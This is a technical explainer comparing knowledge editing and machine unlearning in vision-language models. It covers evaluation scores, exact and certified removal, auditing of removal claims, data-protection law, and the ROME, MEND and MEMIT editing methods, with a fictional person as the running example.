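# Correcting and removing knowledge in vision-language models: knowledge editing compared with machine unlearning

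## What a vision-language model knows and the two ways to change it

A vision-language model, which many papers call a multimodal large language model, is a neural network that takes images and text and answers in text. To say which country a glacier in a photograph lies in, the model has to recognise the glacier and then supply a fact that is not in the picture. It learns to do both from very large collections of images and text. The same training leaves wrong, outdated and private information in the weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Retraining from scratch on cleaned data would deal with all of it, but this is very expensive, and people who work with a downloaded model usually lack the original data.

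Knowledge editing and machine unlearning both take less compute than retraining a model. Knowledge editing changes a trained model so that it gives a chosen new answer on one subject and otherwise behaves as before. Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it resembles one that never trained on certain data or never learned a certain fact.

Editing started with text. *Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2023) credits Sinitsin and colleagues with proposing model editing in 2020, and extends it to vision-language models with a benchmark called MMEdit. Unlearning was applied to image classifiers, where forgetting can mean little more than reassigning a label, and then to language models. One early experiment used about three million tokens (word fragments) of book and synthetic text to make a Llama model forget Harry Potter. Nobody has that much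 material on a private person's face, so *Single Image Unlearning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) brought unlearning to vision-language models with a method that needs one training image per person or object. The method targets only recognition, so the model should stop recognising Donald Trump in a picture but still be able to state that he was president.

### From photograph to answer

A vision-language model is shown a photograph of Mara Lind and says it shows Ines Korda (both women are fictional). When asked in plain text where Mara Lind lives, the same model gives her home address. The model needs to have the wrong name corrected and the address removed.

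Suppose someone uploads the photograph and asks "Where does this person live?" In the usual design, as Wu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, lay it out, the input passes through a vision encoder, a projector and a language backbone. Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, write the steps as formulas for LLaVA, an openly available model family that much of this research uses:

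- The vision encoder *g* turns the image X_v into a sequence of vectors, Z_v = g(X_v).
- The projector *W* maps these vectors into the space in which the backbone represents words, H_v = W·Z_v.
- The question X_t goes through the backbone's ordinary text input stage and becomes a second sequence, H_t.
- The backbone *f* receives the two sequences joined end to end, f([H_v, H_t]), and generates the answer one token at a time.

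The photograph takes up 576 positions in LLaVA, far more than the question. The backbone passes all positions through a stack of layers, 32 in the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions, and then a small network called an MLP reworks each position separately. Some models work differently. Llama 3.2 Vision, for example, brings the image in through extra attention blocks inside the backbone.

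### Recognition and facts

To answer the question about the photograph, the model needs two separate pieces of knowledge. One is the image-entity binding, the link between what the image shows and the identity the model assigns to it. The other is an entity relation, a fact that links an entity to something else, such as a person to an address. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MC-MKE*, write the binding as a pair (i, e), image and entity, and the relation as a triple (s, r, o), subject, relation and object. Where the recognised entity e is the subject s, the two combine:

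(i, e) × (s, r, o) = (i, r, o)

A user sees only the right-hand side, which consists of an image, the relation asked about, and an answer. A wrong answer can therefore come from misrecognition (a bad binding) or from what Zhang and colleagues call misreading (a bad fact), and the two need different repairs. Suppose the model mistakes a photograph of Mara Lind for one of Ines Korda and gives Korda's profession. A careless edit could replace Korda's profession with Lind's in the model's knowledge about Korda. The model would then answer the photo question correctly, but it would still identify the photograph as Korda's and would have lost a true fact about Korda. A later section tests for a related failure, in which an edit changes only the name attached to a face.

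The formula also shows that the two jobs on Mara Lind interfere. As long as the model identifies her photograph as Korda's, a stranger who has only the photograph cannot get her address from it. Once that error is corrected, the stranger can get her name from the photograph and, if the model still has her address, use the name to get it. Whoever maintains the model should therefore remove the address first, or at least repeat the address test after the correction.

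Researchers ask about a fact in two ways because it has two halves, the binding and the relation. An image question ("Where does the person in this photo live?") needs both, while a text-only question ("Where does Mara Lind live?") needs only the relation. "Text-only" is a slightly loose label, since Zhang and colleagues pair their text questions with a black image to keep the input format constant.

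Models often answer the two kinds of question differently. Cohen and colleagues first asked each model to name the people, landmarks, logos and paintings in a set of pictures, and kept only those it named correctly. On the 925 that LLaVA-1.5-7B recognised, it answered 45.3% of factual questions correctly when the text gave the name and 27.6% when the picture replaced the name. For Qwen2-VL, a newer design, the figures were 47.6% and 43.3%. The gap has since shrunk but has not closed. *GraphSeer*, a November 2026 study of image retrieval, tested Qwen3.5-27B on two benchmarks and reports 6% and 11% correct from the photo, against 8% and 14% when the question named the entity. The model could name the entity in 35% and 47% of cases, so most of its failures in those cases must be failures to recall the facts.

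Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, sorted such failures for four open models. They counted an entity as recognised if the model answered yes to its true name and no to three decoys. When the model answered a question about a photo wrongly, they asked again with the entity's name in the question. On the questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, the model failed to recognise the entity in 9.2–22.7% of cases. In another 36.8–37.7%, it recognised the entity but still answered wrongly when given the name. In 14.4–21.0%, it answered the photo question wrongly but answered correctly once given the name. Vo and colleagues stress that these labels are based on behaviour, and a model can pass the yes/no check with only a coarse representation of the entity. The third group matters most for anyone deleting data, because the model held the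 fact but the photo question did not retrieve it, so a model that fails to give Mara Lind's address from her photo may still hold it.

Unlearning also transfers unevenly between images and text. In tests on Qwen3-VL-8B, *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) found that unlearning with image questions carried over to text-only questions better than the reverse, but that neither carried over completely.

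### Where the two sit in the network

Many editing methods rely on an account by Wu and colleagues of how the backbone processes an image. In the early layers, attention combines the scattered image vectors into one representation of the entity, a step called binding. MLPs in the middle layers then add facts about that entity, and later layers read out the fact needed to answer the question. If this is right, a correction to how the model identifies Mara Lind's photo belongs in the early layers or before them, while her address is stored in the middle layers.

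The outline fits some models better than others. Wu and colleagues cite *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) in support of it, but that paper's main result is that LLaVA-style models form a representation of the entity late. Venhoff and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer to identify which of 50 object classes an image showed. The classifiers did poorly until the middle-to-late layers in three LLaVA-style models, but did well from the first layers in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which were trained on far more image data. Late formation would explain the gap between image and text questions, because early MLPs supply the facts in the text-only backbone, and a representation that forms after those layers can't be used to retrieve facts from them.

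As a causal test, Venhoff and colleagues ran the text-only backbone on the entity's name and copied its early MLP outputs into the LLaVA models. This recovered 35% of the lost accuracy on average. Copying the outputs to random positions recovered 16%, so roughly half of the effect depends on copying them to the right positions.

Cohen and colleagues reached a compatible result with a different method. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on two pictures and swapped the internal image vectors from one run into the other at a chosen layer. The swap changed whom the model named only before about layer 20, because by then the identity had moved to other positions. In *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, however, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) traced the decisive MLPs in LLaVA to layers 1–4, compared with layers 4–7 in its text-only counterpart. They disturbed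 the words that refer to the picture ("this building") but not the picture itself, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Even text-only models don't keep a fact in a single place. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched two such models for the smallest set of layers that still produced a given fact. The sets usually contained several layers with gaps between them, and for most facts at least one alternative set also worked. An edit can succeed at any step the computation has to pass through, but deletion is harder because blocking one route to Mara Lind's address may leave another open.

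### The two requests

In this section, f(i, x; θ) is the answer that a model with weights θ gives to image i and question x, where i is empty for a text-only question. The old answer is y, the desired new answer is y′, and the changed weights are θ′. The editing column below follows Wu and colleagues. The parallel with unlearning comes from *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which states it for text-only models.

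| | Editing request | Unlearning request |
|---|---|---|
| What the maintainer supplies | Photo i, question x "Who is this?", old answer y "Ines Korda", new answer y′ "Mara Lind" | Question x "Where does Mara Lind live?", old answer y (her address) |
| On the questions in scope | f(i, x; θ′) = y′ | f(i, x; θ′) ≠ y |
| On all other questions | f(i, x; θ′) = f(i, x; θ) | f(i, x; θ′) = f(i, x; θ) |

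Editing and unlearning differ only in the middle row. An edit specifies the new answer, while unlearning only rules out the old one, so a false address, a refusal or a string of nonsense would all satisfy the condition. *Editing as Unlearning* prefers a refusal such as "I don't know", because this is how a well-trained model responds to things it never learned. *Single Image Unlearning* tested a model on 190 private photographs that could not have been in its training data. The model tended to reply "man", "woman" or a wrong name such as "John", so the paper chose wrong names as the training target.

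Read literally, the inequality is also a weak requirement, because a model can meet it by giving the right street and leaving out the house number. The stricter standard compares the changed model with one trained without the data. Exact and certified unlearning, covered in the next section, provide guarantees based on that comparison.

### Forget set, retain set and three scores

The forget set contains examples of what the model should forget, and the retain set contains examples of what it should keep. To remove Mara Lind's address, the forget set contains questions about where she lives that identify her by name or by photo. The retain set contains other people's details and, if only the address must be removed, her profession and her face.

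What a model should forget and what it should keep depend on the request. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, start from the legal right to erasure and put every question about a person in the same set. Their benchmark has 60 synthetic people, of whom the model must forget one or five. Under that rule, Mara Lind's profession moves into the forget set, along with any question that would let someone work out who she is. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) likewise assigns each concept to only one set, and uses separate examples for training and testing. Without that separation, a model could pass by suppressing only its answers to the questions it trained on.

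Editing research uses three scores, which Cheng and colleagues adapted to images:

- **Reliability** is the share of edits for which the model gives the new answer to the edited question. Shown the original photo and asked "Who is this?", it should answer "Mara Lind". Some papers call this efficacy.
- **Generality** is success on equivalent inputs. Text generality rewords the question ("What is this woman's name?") and image generality changes the picture (Mara Lind on another day, in other light).
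- **Locality** is the share of unrelated questions on which the answer stays the same as before. Text locality uses questions without an image, image locality questions with one, such as a photo of somebody who merely looks like her.

The definitions vary, which affects the scores. Cheng and colleagues count generality as agreement with the edited model's own answer to the original question, so a model that gives the same wrong answer each time could still get credit. *DualEdit* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) requires the intended answer. Cheng and colleagues also generated their alternative images from captions. That may work for a ladder or a skyscraper, but an image generated from "a woman at a desk" will not have Mara Lind's face.

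Locality has to be measured on both text and images. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned only the visual side of LLaVA, text locality was 100% because the language backbone was untouched, but image locality was only 18.8%. Reliability, at 99.9%, did not reflect this damage.

Results on the forget set correspond to reliability, and those on the retain set to locality. Measuring generality requires forget-set questions and images held out from training.

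### Low-rank adapters

Many of the edits and unlearning runs in later sections leave the original weights unchanged and train a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small addition to a weight matrix. The model uses W + BA in place of a matrix W, and only B and A change during training. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, which makes 65,536 numbers to train, or about 0.4% as many. BA can shift W in at most eight independent directions. Training the adapter takes less compute than training W, but the effect is not confined to one fact, because every input that passes through the matrix also passes through the adapter.

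The maintainer can permanently add the adapter's update BA to the weights W or store it as a separate file. A separate adapter is easy to remove, which is useful if a correction later turns out to be wrong. This is a weakness for deletion, because anyone who has the files can run the model without the adapter and recover Mara Lind's address.

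## Deciding what removal must achieve and what can be guaranteed

When Mara Lind asks a maintainer to make a model forget her home address, the request can mean at least four things. The maintainer has to choose one before changing any weights, and has to know what observation would show that the change failed. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that much of the confusion about unlearning comes from treating removal from a model and suppression of its outputs as the same thing.

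### Four goals and how each one fails

Suppression is the least demanding goal. It requires only that the model stop giving the address, whether or not its weights still hold it. A filter that blocks the address in the output would be enough, and Bogen and colleagues also class most unlearning methods for generative models as suppression. Suppression fails if any question about where she lives, in any wording and with or without a photo, produces the address. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) cites several studies in which paraphrased or multilingual questions brought back supposedly forgotten content. Because suppression concerns only the model's answers, it has not failed if someone can read the address out of the model's internal states.

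Association removal cuts the link between an image and what the model knows, and leaves the knowledge reachable by name. Cheng and Amiri (2023), in *MultiDelete for Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, define it for a pair of image I and text T:

E[φ(f′(I, T)) − φ(f(I_p, T_q))] ≈ 0

Here f is the original model, f′ is the changed one, I_p and T_q come from two different pairs, and φ reads out the model's joint representation of image and text. On average, the changed model should represent the deleted pair as the original represented an unrelated image and text. (Differences can cancel in an average, so the squared distance that Cheng and Amiri suggest for training is a stricter condition.) The separate representations of the image and the text should not change. Their example is a social network that removes a user's "like" but keeps both the user and the post. For Mara Lind, the model should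 match her photo to her name no better than to a stranger's name. If it still picks her name from a list more often than chance, the link remains. Association removal is the wrong goal for her address, because the model can meet it and still correctly answer "Where does Mara Lind live?"

Concept removal removes both the link and the fact. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) defines the target as a hypothetical model trained on everything except the examples that express the concept, here every page and caption that gives the address. The changed model should be statistically indistinguishable from this hypothetical one. Removal has failed if a linked question, a classifier on the changed model's internal states or a little further training recovers the address more often than the same method would from a model never trained on it.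 The comparison is necessary because a model can produce the address by chance. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model retrained without any example of a particular phone number may still generate it, because the model has learned what phone numbers look like.

The last goal is to remove the influence of particular training data, for example two photos that Mara Lind uploaded and now withdraws. The reference is a model retrained on everything except those photos, and removal has failed if a test can distinguish the changed model from the retrained one. One common test is a membership inference attack, which predicts from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data. TOFU, a benchmark for language models, compares how much more probability the changed and retrained models assign to correct answers than to wrong ones. Forgetting too much is also a failure. As Yoon and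 colleagues note, a retrained model may still give partly correct answers, so a model that refuses to answer any question about her does not match it.

Each of these goals is harder to prove than the one before, but meeting one doesn't guarantee meeting another. A model may still state the address after the influence of the two photos has been removed, and suppressing the address may leave all of the photos' influence in place. Researchers also disagree about terms. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of data, while Triantafillou and colleagues call that "untraining" and want to keep "unlearning" for removing concepts. A maintainer who reads that a method "unlearns" should therefore find out which reference model, if any, it was compared with.

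### Deleting data and deleting facts

Suppose the captions of the two withdrawn photos give Mara Lind's address, and a thousand web pages give it too. Triantafillou and colleagues use a measure of memorisation that shows what deleting one example x, with correct answer y, will do:

mem(x) = P[f(x) = y, trained with x] − P[f(x) = y, trained without x]

If models trained with one of the captions complete the address correctly 97% of the time, and models trained without it 96% of the time, the score is 0.01. Leaving out both captions will hardly make more difference, because a model still learns the fact from the thousand pages. Triantafillou and colleagues conclude that for examples like these, the right way to remove the data's influence is to leave the model as it is. If the address had appeared only in the two captions, removing both would have removed the fact as well.

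Deleting the address may also leave other effects of the photos in place, such as what the model learned about how her face and her office look. Yoon and colleagues give a case where such leftover effects matter more. A developer trains a model on mathematical reasoning examples without permission and must later remove them. Making the model fail on those exact questions is easy, but the model may still have the general skill they taught. The retraining standard allows this only if a model trained without the examples would also have that skill.

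Bogen and colleagues use a real image generator, CommonCanvas, to show the limits of retraining. It was trained only on images under Creative Commons licences, so it amounts to a model retrained without unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw something very like him, because people had taken and licensed photographs at places such as Disney World. The same thing could happen with a face. Somebody has to decide whether the forget set includes family photos, or pictures with Mara Lind in the background, and then find them all. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which methods designed for a complete forget set failed catastrophically when the developer knew only part of it.

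Even a complete forget set would not stop the model from inferring facts about a person. In another example from Bogen and colleagues, a user supplies some public details about a person, and the model combines them with what it learned from similar people to infer that person's health status. Deleting all of the person's own records would not prevent this.

### Exact unlearning

Two training runs on the same data produce different weights, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore define exact unlearning by comparing distributions of models. Training on an example and then unlearning it must give the same distribution as never training on it. Retraining from scratch without the example automatically meets this definition, but it requires a full training run.

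Their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), reduces that cost by limiting in advance how far an example can spread:

1. The developer splits the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, with no exchange between them.
2. Within a shard, the developer adds the data slice by slice and saves the weights before each new slice.
3. To answer a question, all the models run and vote.
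4. To delete an example, the developer finds its shard, goes back to the weights saved before its slice, and retrains only that model from there.

With S shards of R slices each, handling one deletion is at best (R + 1)S/2 times as fast as full retraining, or 510 times for 20 shards of 50 slices. The measured gains were far smaller, partly because requests do not come one at a time, and eight random requests affect about seven of the 20 shards. With these settings, the speed-up was 4.63 for eight requests on a dataset of shopping records and 2.45 for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder image classification task, 39 requests gave a speed-up of only 1.36, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points because each model had seen only a twentieth of the images. Starting from a pretrained model reduced the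 loss to about two points, but the guarantee then does not cover the pretraining data.

According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), the guarantee also requires that people choose what to delete without reference to the models the developer has released. If their choices depend on those models, the developer needs a modified scheme, such as one that draws the shards independently of one another.

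SISA must be set up before training, so it can't be applied to an existing vision-language model that was trained without shards. Bogen and colleagues make this point about Llama 3 405B, a large language model whose developers did not train it in shards. Someone who fine-tunes such a model could still shard the fine-tuning data and train one low-rank adapter per shard. Deleting a customer's photo would then require retraining only one adapter. The guarantee would cover the fine-tuning photos but not any information about the customer already in the base model.

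### Certified removal

Certified removal replaces "the same distribution" with "a distribution within a proved distance". Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, call a removal procedure M (ε, δ)-certified if, for every dataset D, every example x in it and every set T of possible models,

P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D \ x) ∈ T) + δ

and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. A is the training procedure and D \ x is the data without x. Let T be all the models on which an examiner's test reports "Mara Lind's photo was in the training data", and suppose the test wrongly reports this for 5% of models that never saw the photo. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, values that Guo and colleagues use in their experiments, it can report it for at most 2.718 × 0.05 + 0.0001, or 13.6%, of the models from which the maintainer removed the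 photo. With ε = 0.1 the limit is 5.5%. With ε = 3 it comes out above 100%, so for this test the certificate would rule out nothing.

The removal itself is a single correction to the weights:

w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

The trained weights are w*, Δ is the gradient that the removed example contributed, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on all the remaining examples. The step brings the weights close to those retraining would have produced, but the remaining difference can still reveal the removed example. In an example from Guo and colleagues, one weight in a linear model is nonzero only if a certain example was in the data, so shrinking that weight almost to zero still reveals that the example was there. They therefore add random noise to the loss during the original training, which hides the small error each removal leaves behind. These errors add up, and once they exceed a preset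 limit, the developer has to retrain.

The method is fast where it applies. Guo and colleagues trained linear classifiers for scene recognition on features from a public image network. One removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining, and the classifiers supported more than 10,000 removals before the budget ran out. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%.

A pretrained vision-language model breaks the assumptions behind this result:

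- The proof needs a convex loss, one with a single lowest point, so that a step based on local curvature leads towards the weights that retraining would give. The loss of a deep network has many low points, and retraining may end at a different one. Cheng and Amiri note that convexity often fails for models that combine images and text.
- Computing H takes all the remaining training data, which a maintainer with a downloaded model does not have.
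- The developer must have added the noise during the original training.
- For a model with seven billion weights, H would have about 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries.

Certifying only a last linear layer avoids these problems, but Mara Lind's face and address may be anywhere in the network below it. Neither assumption is a permanent barrier, given research since 2019. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) cites certified methods for neural networks and non-convex losses, and *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) addresses the missing data. But as of Bogen and colleagues' review, nearly all methods with such proofs were designed for models that predict from a fixed set of labels, and they do not carry over directly to models that generate text.

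Differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one example can affect the model, satisfies the inequality without any removal step. Guo and colleagues accept it as sufficient, while Bourtoule and colleagues reject it because some influence always remains. The dispute hardly matters for a widely published fact, because the guarantee weakens as the number of pages containing the fact grows. Triantafillou and colleagues explain that if the bound for one example is ε, the standard bound for k examples is kε. An ε of 0.1 for one page becomes 100 for a thousand pages, and the resulting factor of e^100 is too large to be a useful limit.

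### What an edit guarantees

The guarantees above all compare the changed model with a model trained on other data. An edit has no such reference model. An editing request defines success by two equalities, the new answer in scope and the old answers elsewhere, but an editing method does not prove that they hold. After correcting the model's answer about the photo of Mara Lind, the maintainer can check that the model now gives her name for that photo and that question, and can constrain or test some other inputs, but never all of them. Even if both equalities held everywhere, they would not show whether the mislabelled photo that caused the error still influences the model.

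Triantafillou and colleagues suggest that editing could use as its reference the model that would have resulted from training on the correct facts from the start. They leave the formal definition to future work.

| Method | Best available guarantee | What it requires | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge edit | New answer on the edited input, unchanged answers on the inputs chosen as constraints | The weights and the edited example | The old fact by other routes, and all influence of the training data |
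| Suppression by fine-tuning or filter | None beyond the questions tested | Examples of what to block | The fact in the weights, and the data's influence |
| Retraining from scratch | Same distribution of models as training without the forget set | All remaining data and the full cost of training | Whatever the remaining data teach |
| SISA | The same, for models trained in shards | Sharded training from the start, with saved weights | Whatever the remaining data teach |
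| Certified removal (Guo and colleagues) | Distribution within (ε, δ) of training without the example | Convex loss, remaining data, noise during training | Whatever the remaining data teach, and influence up to the bound |

None of these methods guarantees concept removal in general, but retraining and SISA achieve it when the forget set contains every example that expresses the concept. Later sections discuss editing an answer into a refusal, which Li and colleagues treat as a form of unlearning in *Editing as Unlearning*, and how far methods remove associations and concepts in practice.

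### Checking a claim of removal

Suppose a company tells Mara Lind that it has retrained its model without her photos. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that nobody can confirm this from the weights. Each step of ordinary training moves the weights by the average gradient of a small batch of examples, and different batches can have almost the same average. A company that kept a training log could therefore replace every logged batch containing one of her photos with a batch that contains none but produces nearly the same step, leaving the saved weights unchanged. An inspector who recomputed each step from the altered log, allowing for small numerical differences between computers, would find nothing wrong.

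Thudi and colleagues call this forging and draw two conclusions. First, if training with and without the photos can produce the same weights, no property of the weights can show that unlearning took place, so an outsider can audit only the process that produced them. Second, a company that claims to have used a certified method must also show that it actually ran it.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, reply that forging is much harder than this suggests. They prove, under mild conditions on the model, that the volume of inputs that can match a given gradient to within a tolerance τ shrinks like τ^((d − r)/2), where d is the number of input dimensions and r is the number of directions in which the gradient barely changes. With τ = 0.01 and d − r = 100, that is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, apart from a constant factor. A forger would need very unusual data, which an inspector could recognise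 with statistical tests. Dixit and colleagues also cite earlier work in which rounding errors made exact forgery unrealistic and forged batches caused larger errors than the normal randomness of training.

An inspector has to accept some mismatch because of hardware differences, and forging becomes easier as the accepted mismatch grows. Thudi and colleagues leave open how much to accept. But even if Dixit and colleagues are right about every realistic tolerance, their tests need the log and the batches the company says it used, so their reply makes audits of the process more credible without making the final weights any more informative. *zkUnlearner* (2025) tries to supply evidence about the process with zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a computation ran correctly without revealing its data. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) accepts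 that retraining-based definitions are generally not auditable and replaces the retrained reference with a test of statistical independence on the model's outputs.

Mara Lind can prove failure more easily than the company can prove success. If she asks the model for her address and it gives the correct one, suppression and concept removal have failed, regardless of what is recorded in the log. She has no comparable test for whether her photos still influence the model, because it may have learned the address from the web pages.

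### What the law requires

Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, lets people demand the erasure of their personal data on certain grounds, such as when they withdraw consent. There are exceptions, for example when a company needs the data to meet a legal obligation. Machine learning researchers often assume that the right extends to models trained on the data, but Bogen and colleagues call that reading "still very much up for debate". They think deleting an entire model over one person's request would probably go too far.

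The European Data Protection Board, which includes the EU's national data protection authorities, addressed part of this question in its Opinion 28/2024. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, and so falls outside the GDPR, only if the likelihood of someone extracting the data from the model and the likelihood of someone obtaining it through queries are both insignificant. Authorities assess this case by case and must consider all means reasonably likely to be used. The standard concerns what people can recover and does not require retraining equivalence. Suppression alone would be a weak basis for meeting it if the weights are public, since anyone can then examine or retrain them.

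In other settings suppression has been enough. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice required Google to remove certain links from search results in the member states, without necessarily requiring it to delete the underlying data. Bogen and colleagues see output suppression as the closest parallel to this delisting, and expect authorities to judge it by whether the effort was reasonable and how hard the information is to extract afterwards. They also find that a filter may have to store the address it blocks. Outside Europe, California gives businesses 45 days to respond to a deletion request, extendable to 90, which rules out full retraining for each person. Virginia's law also includes a right to correction. Bogen and colleagues suggest that a developer could meet it by replacing the wrong data and retraining, but whether an edit would satisfy it is a separate question.

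The right goal therefore depends on the reason for the request. If Mara Lind objects to strangers learning where she lives, the maintainer should aim for concept removal and test it with her name, with her photo and, if the weights are public, with extraction attempts. If she objects that the company used her photos without consent, changing the model's answers does not address her complaint. The developer can delete the photos from the dataset immediately and leave them out of the next full training run, but until then it cannot truthfully say that the current model is free of their influence.

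## Writing a correction into the model

Suppose the maintainer has dealt with Mara Lind's address and now turns to her photo, which the model still labels "Ines Korda". Fine-tuning, MEND, ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit write the correction into the model's weights, while SERAC and IKE keep it outside the weights and apply it only when somebody asks a relevant question. All of these except fine-tuning come from work on text-only models, so one question is how well they work when the subject is a face rather than a name.

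### Training the correction in

Fine-tuning is the simplest choice. The maintainer picks a few layers, often the last layer of the backbone or the projector, and runs gradient descent on the loss −log p(y′ | i, x; θ) until the model answers "Mara Lind". This loss does not mention any other input. Take one weight matrix W in those layers and one position in the input. If k is the vector going into W, and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector coming out, a training step of size η gives

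W′ = W − ηδkᵀ

The update changes the output for any other input vector k₂ by −ηδ(kᵀk₂), so it affects every input whose vector has a nonzero inner product with k, regardless of what that input depicts.

MEND, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2021, trains a small second network in advance to turn this raw gradient into a better update. The gradient is the product of two vectors, δ and k, so for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix the second network only has to transform 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. It trains on example edits, each with a reworded question and an unrelated one, and the loss penalises failed edits and changed answers to the unrelated question. After that, correcting the answer about the photo takes one gradient computation and one pass through the second network. However, Ma, Hong and colleagues point out in *ComprehendEdit* that the second network takes considerable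 memory and training time.

### Calculating the correction

ROME, short for rank-one model editing, calculates the change to the weights directly. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a text-only model, retrieves a fact. They added noise to the subject of sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which lowered the probability of the right continuation by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored the original internal state at one layer and one position at a time. Restoring layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points, and MLPs accounted for most of the effect there.

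They therefore treat the second weight matrix W of a mid-layer MLP as a lookup table, in which a key k goes in and a value v = Wk comes out. An edit takes three steps:

1. Find the key k\*. Run the model on the subject's name after 50 short random beginnings, and average the vectors that enter W at the name's last token.
2. Find the value v\*. Gradient descent searches for an output vector that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "[subject] is a". The weights stay fixed during this search.
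3. Change W so that k\* produces v\*, with as little disturbance as possible to the pairs already stored.

The third step has an exact solution. Let the columns of K and V be the stored keys and values, and assume that W already fits them as well as a matrix can in the least-squares sense, so that (WK − V)Kᵀ = 0. Write the new matrix as W′ = W + Δ. The cross term in the squared error then vanishes:

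‖W′K − V‖² = ‖WK − V‖² + ‖ΔK‖²

Only the last term depends on the edit. With C = KKᵀ it equals tr(ΔCΔᵀ), and the task is to minimise it subject to Δk\* = v\* − Wk\*. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives ΔC = λk\*ᵀ for some vector λ, hence Δ = λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ. The constraint then fixes λ as (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*), and the edit is

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

For any other key k, the output moves by a fraction s of the intended change:

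W′k = Wk + s(v\* − Wk\*), where s = k\*ᵀC⁻¹k / k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*

As a two-dimensional example, let W and C both be the identity matrix, k\* = (1, 0) and v\* = (0, 1). The old output for k\* is (1, 0), so the required change is (−1, 1), and W′ has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Key | Old output | New output | Share of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100% |
| (0, 1), orthogonal to it | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0% |
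| (0.8, 0.6), a unit key with overlap 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) | 80% |

If the third key comes from another photo of Mara Lind, the 80% is generality, which the maintainer wants. If it comes from a photo of Ines Korda, the same 80% damages locality, and the model may start calling Korda "Mara Lind". The formula contains only the vectors, so it gives the same result in both cases. An edit can be both general and local only to the extent that the keys for Lind's photos are already close to each other and far from the keys for Korda's.

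The matrix C helps a little because it gives less weight to directions that many stored keys share. Suppose the first coordinate is large for every face and the second is specific to Mara Lind, so that C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, and let k\* = (1, 1). A generic face at (1, 0) then receives 10% of the change, compared with 50% if C = I. But Meng and colleagues estimate C from Wikipedia text, which may not show which directions faces share.

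CounterFact tests edits with deliberately false facts, so a model cannot pass because it already half-knew the answer. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer in 100.0% of cases and in 96.4% of reworded ones. It still preferred the right answer for 75.4% of closely related subjects, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning one layer also reached 100.0% on the edited statement, but the model then preferred the right answer for only 40.4% of related subjects. After a MEND edit, that figure was 37.9%.

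### From one correction to thousands

ROME handles one fact at a time. MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, stores many at once with

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the new keys, R holds the differences between the target and current values, and C₀ is a weighted estimate of KKᵀ. The update minimizes the errors on new and old facts together, instead of fitting the new facts exactly. In the two-dimensional example with C₀ = I, one update would move the edited key's value only halfway to its target, so the result depends on the weight given to C₀. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a text-only model with six billion parameters), starting with the lowest and recomputing the keys after each. After MEMIT edited 10,000 facts in GPT-J, the model gave the new answer for 96.7% of them, compared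 with 21.0% after ROME was applied 10,000 times in a row.

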